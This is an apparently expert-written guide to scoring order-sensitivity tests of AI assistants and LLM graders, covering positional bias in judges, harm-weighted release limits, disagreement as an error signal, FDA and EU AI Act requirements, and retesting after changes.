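Before attributing a missed bug to the model, the team checks that the logged prompt contains the complete faulty file and any other file needed to recognize the bug. If anything is missing, the team fixes the step that cut it and reruns the test. Otherwise, the team places the faulty file in each position in the logged prompt and sends each version directly to the model several times.

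## Scoring the test and deciding on release

Tests of order produce pairs of answers to the same request. The team must decide which pairs differ in content and which differences are serious enough to block a release. A language model can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but its judgment may depend on which answer comes first.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

Suppose an assistant recommends "start labetalol 200 mg twice daily" with its input in one order and "labetalol, 200 mg BID" with it in the other. A doctor would read these as the same advice, because BID means twice a day. A program can match them by extracting the drug, dose and frequency from each answer and converting abbreviations and brand names to a standard form. Such rules take little compute and give the same result every time they run on the same answers, but they can miss a "do not" or a condition such as "unless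 the patient has asthma".

Experts catch more of these differences, but they cost more and may disagree. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), four medical experts chose the better of two summaries for 246 pairs. All four agreed on an average of only 19% of the pairs in each dataset. Experts should agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether two answers would lead to different treatment. They should not know which order produced which answer.

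A second language model can also compare the answers, for example by checking whether one implies the other. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested this method against rule-based comparison on free-text answers. The two flagged wrong answers about equally well, so a team may not need a model to compare short answers.

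Even a fairly accurate grader can greatly overstate the flip rate. Suppose that 5% of pairs really differ, and the grader detects 90% of these but also flags 4% of the pairs that agree. The measured flip rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.083.$$

Nearly half of the flagged pairs are false alarms, so experts should check every flagged pair. They should also check a sample of the unflagged pairs to estimate how many differences the grader missed.

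The team should also compare the grader with experts before relying on it. Simple agreement is a poor measure here because a grader that always answered "same" would agree with perfect experts on 95% of these pairs, even though its Cohen's kappa would be zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) recommends making a chance-corrected measure such as kappa the main result when testing a grader.

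### Order effects in model graders

*Bias in the Loop* tested three models as judges of code. Each of 5,352 pairs contained one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge had to pick the better one. The table shows the judges' accuracy, in percent, with a neutral prompt.

| Judge | Place of correct answer | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1st | 67.5 | 74.4 | 58.4 |
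| | 2nd | 75.4 | 79.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1st | 61.0 | 67.4 | 62.4 |
| | 2nd | 44.3 | 49.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT (version not stated) | 1st | 80.0 | 82.9 | 77.5 |

Qwen3-4B did better when the correct answer came second, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when it came first. To save money, the researchers reported GPT's results only with the correct answer first, so we don't know how order affects its performance.

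Qwen2.5-Coder-3B showed no ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones on the test-generation pairs. It chose the first answer 62.4% of the time when that answer was correct and 62.0% of the time when it was wrong. When given the same prompt twice, it repeated its verdict on only about half of these pairs.

Qwen3-4B's order effect was largest on difficult pairs. On code generation, moving the correct answer from first to second place raised its accuracy by 0.6 points on easy pairs and 12.2 points on hard ones. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest, so the figures for the two orders may be based on somewhat different pairs.

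Larger judges can also be biased. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot replies, each in both orders, and measured how far the first reply's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so some might show less bias in normal use.

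Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Asking a grader the same question several times therefore can't rule out an order effect. A small average bias can't rule one out either, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.3 70B's average bias was 5.7 points on the chatbot replies, where 7.7% of its verdicts changed with the order. On a harder set of questions, 25.3% changed.

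A grader's bias on one task may not predict its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias averaged only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' tests. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, 908 of the same model's results depended on the order of the summaries. It favored the second summary in 794 of those and the first in one.

The layout of the prompt also affects positional bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare pairs of news summaries, with the source article placed either before or after the pair. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the summary in first position both before and after the two summaries were swapped for 52% of pairs, and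 the one in second position both times for 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first position both times for 7% of pairs and the second for 26%.

Grading each answer separately avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of items in the scoring instructions could still affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tests for this by rotating the list of possible scores, or the list of criteria when a prompt contains several. A team that uses a written scoring scale can do the same.

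### Grading both orders

The usual remedy is to grade each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and accept a winner only if it wins both times. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo this way to judge medical summaries written by Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often the verdict depended on the order.

| Material summarized | Dataset | Order-dependent verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
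| Patients' questions | MEDIQA-QS | 12 |
| | MeQSum | 16 |
| Answers to medical questions | MEDIQA-ANS | 36 |
| | MEDIQA-MAS | 26 |
| Conversations with doctors | MedDialog-EN | 34 |

Chen and colleagues counted all of these as ties. Their percentages imply about 62 such pairs out of 246. The experts' combined verdict was also a tie for about 37 of the 62, but they preferred one summary in the other 25. Counting all 62 as ties therefore removed the effect of order but hid a difference that experts could see in about 40% of these cases. Each dataset had only about 50 pairs, so the differences between datasets are uncertain.

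Scoring a changed verdict as a tie makes most sense if order decides only close cases. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this, since the judges' verdicts changed mostly on texts that teachers had ranked as similarly easy to read. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs with changed verdicts were hardly more alike in wording or structure than other pairs, but nearly all the pairs they tested were very similar.

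Letting the judge itself declare a tie is less reliable. When Zarei and colleagues added "equal" as a possible verdict, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight combinations, and judges often chose "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. Disagreement was 11% to 36% when judges first wrote an analysis and then compared the summaries on four separate criteria with "equal" allowed, compared with 24% to 53% when they simply had to name the better summary. However, judges using this longer method chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, because they usually chose "equal" both times.

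For a release decision, a tie should not automatically count as a pass. When the two orders give different verdicts, *Bias in the Loop* recommends collecting more evidence, such as by compiling the code or running tests, or else sending the case to a person. That person should judge first without seeing the model's preference, which could influence the decision. An expert should also decide if a grader only checks whether two answers agree and its verdict changes after a swap.

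### Weighing changes by harm

A flip rate counts every change equally, whatever its effect on the patient. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant which drug to give a pregnant woman with high blood pressure. Labetalol and nifedipine are both standard choices, but she should not take lisinopril because it can injure the fetus.

| First order | Second order | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Labetalol | Nifedipine | Both drugs are acceptable |
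| Labetalol | Lisinopril | The second answer could seriously harm the fetus |

Each row adds one flip to the total, so a system that switches between acceptable drugs in 8% of cases has a higher flip rate than one that switches to a contraindicated drug in 2%, although the second system is far more dangerous.

Weighting each kind of change solves part of the problem. If a switch between acceptable drugs counts as 1 and a switch to a contraindicated one as 100, the first system scores 8 per 100 cases and the second 200. But a single total still lets a drop in harmless changes offset a rise in dangerous ones. A system with 150 harmless changes and one dangerous change would score the same as one with 50 harmless changes and two dangerous ones. Setting a separate limit for each class of harm prevents this.

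### Setting limits

Clinicians (or security engineers, for code) should define the classes before seeing any results, then classify each changed answer without knowing which order or version of the system produced it. The table gives invented limits for a test with 600 independent cases.

| Harm | Medical example | Code example | Highest acceptable rate | Most changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
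| Severe | Switch to a contraindicated drug | Missing permission check | 0.5% | 0 |
| Moderate | Switch to a less effective drug | Wrong total in a report | 2% | 6 |
| Minor | An unnecessary repeat blood test | Slower code | 10% | 47 |
| None | Switch to another acceptable drug | Different variable names | No limit | – |

The last column is stricter than the rate itself because a system can do well by luck. If the true rate of moderate changes were 2%, the test would produce 12 on average, and would produce 6 or fewer less than 5% of the time. A result of 6 or fewer is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 2%.

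A strict limit also rejects some good systems. A system whose true rate of severe changes is 0.1%, well under the limit, would produce at least one severe change in 600 cases about 45% of the time. Using 950 cases and allowing one severe change would give the same protection against a 0.5% rate but reject this system only about 25% of the time. Experts should still investigate that one change, since it may reveal a fault that the team can fix.

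The 600 cases must also give the system a realistic chance to make a severe mistake. A case in which the patient can safely take every common drug can't be used to test whether the system switches to a contraindicated one. The team should also count changes caused by random variation, because the wrong drug harms the patient whatever caused the change. Repeated runs help to find the cause.

The right limits depend on how the answer is used. In a discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers both how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). On that basis, an assistant that orders drugs itself would need stricter limits than one whose suggestions a pharmacist checks.

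### Disagreement as a warning

After release, disagreement between answers can also show which responses a person should check. Eryılmaz and colleagues tested this idea in a pre-registered study of seven open-weights models. They sampled ten answers to each medical question and measured how widely the answers varied.

The table shows how well this variation identified wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the gain in accuracy when the system answered only the half of the questions with the least disagreement.

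| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long patient records (LongHealth) | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 0.69 | 10.3 |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| Emergency department decisions (MIMIC-IV-ED) | 0.56 | 4.3 |

Disagreement was a moderately useful warning on the first two tasks and a weak one on the others. It was still more useful than majority voting, which raised accuracy by only 0.15 points with the same ten answers. However, the gains in the table require a person to handle the other half of the questions.

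The study sampled answers repeatedly without changing the order of the input, so it doesn't show how well disagreement between orders identifies errors. Reordering could reveal some mistakes that repetition misses. A model that always picks the first option may give the same wrong answer ten times and change it only when that option moves. A team can measure how well a changed answer predicts an error by using questions with known answers and comparing the error rate of answers that changed after reordering with the error rate of those that didn't.

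Neither method can detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. On the emergency department task, the models' repeated answers agreed 83% of the time when the answer was right and 79% when it was wrong, so disagreement was a weak sign of error there. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement should help decide which answers to check, but that its absence should never be treated as proof that an answer is correct.

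Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models with five wordings of the prompt. Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters, was the most consistent, yet its accuracy was only 33.0% to 43.5% across three datasets. On 77 of 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer under all five wordings. Hariprasad did not vary the order of the options, so a preference for one letter may explain some of these errors.

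The release decision therefore also needs a limit on severe errors in questions with known answers, including errors the model makes in every order, such as recommending lisinopril to the pregnant patient.

### What official rules require

US guidance on AI in medical devices is still developing. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which sets no requirements but asks for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterward and other topics. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that patients, healthcare providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments.

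An earlier FDA draft covers AI-enabled devices more broadly. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reports that the 67-page draft covers risks and data throughout a product's life. As of February 2026, the FDA still listed the final version among its planned guidance.

FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is already final. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will assess them. The law firm Knobbe notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

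Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose and to perform consistently throughout their life. AI that is a medical device or part of one counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to such devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2, 2028, so manufacturers should confirm the current date.

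Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions errors, inconsistencies and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not the order of inputs. The FDA's announcement of its discussion paper doesn't list order among the main topics either. A manufacturer can still present an order test as evidence of robustness, since an answer that changes when someone reorders a list of allergies is a clear inconsistency. A general-purpose coding assistant usually falls outside both the US device rules and the EU's high-risk category, so its developers have to set their own requirements.

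### Testing again after changes

A test result applies only to the system tested. Even switching between models from the same family can change the bias. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the first reply's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and by 12.5 points with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the prompt, such as by adding or removing solved examples, can matter as much. A new search engine changes which passages the model receives, how misleading they are and where they appear.

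| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | All tests |
| Prompt or template | All tests that use it |
| Search method, reranker or document store | Whole-system tests and the passage sweep |
| Grader | Scoring of the stored answers, old and new |

Rescoring old answers with a new grader prevents the team from mistaking a stricter grader for a less reliable assistant, and it requires no new runs of the system.

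Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. The team should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and run the same small set of questions on a regular schedule. If the results shift, it should repeat the full test.

The full test should include some new questions each time. A team that keeps adjusting its prompt until the system passes the same 600 cases may have fixed only those cases. For a medical device in the United States, the change control plan is a good place to specify which order tests the manufacturer will repeat and which limits the new version must meet.
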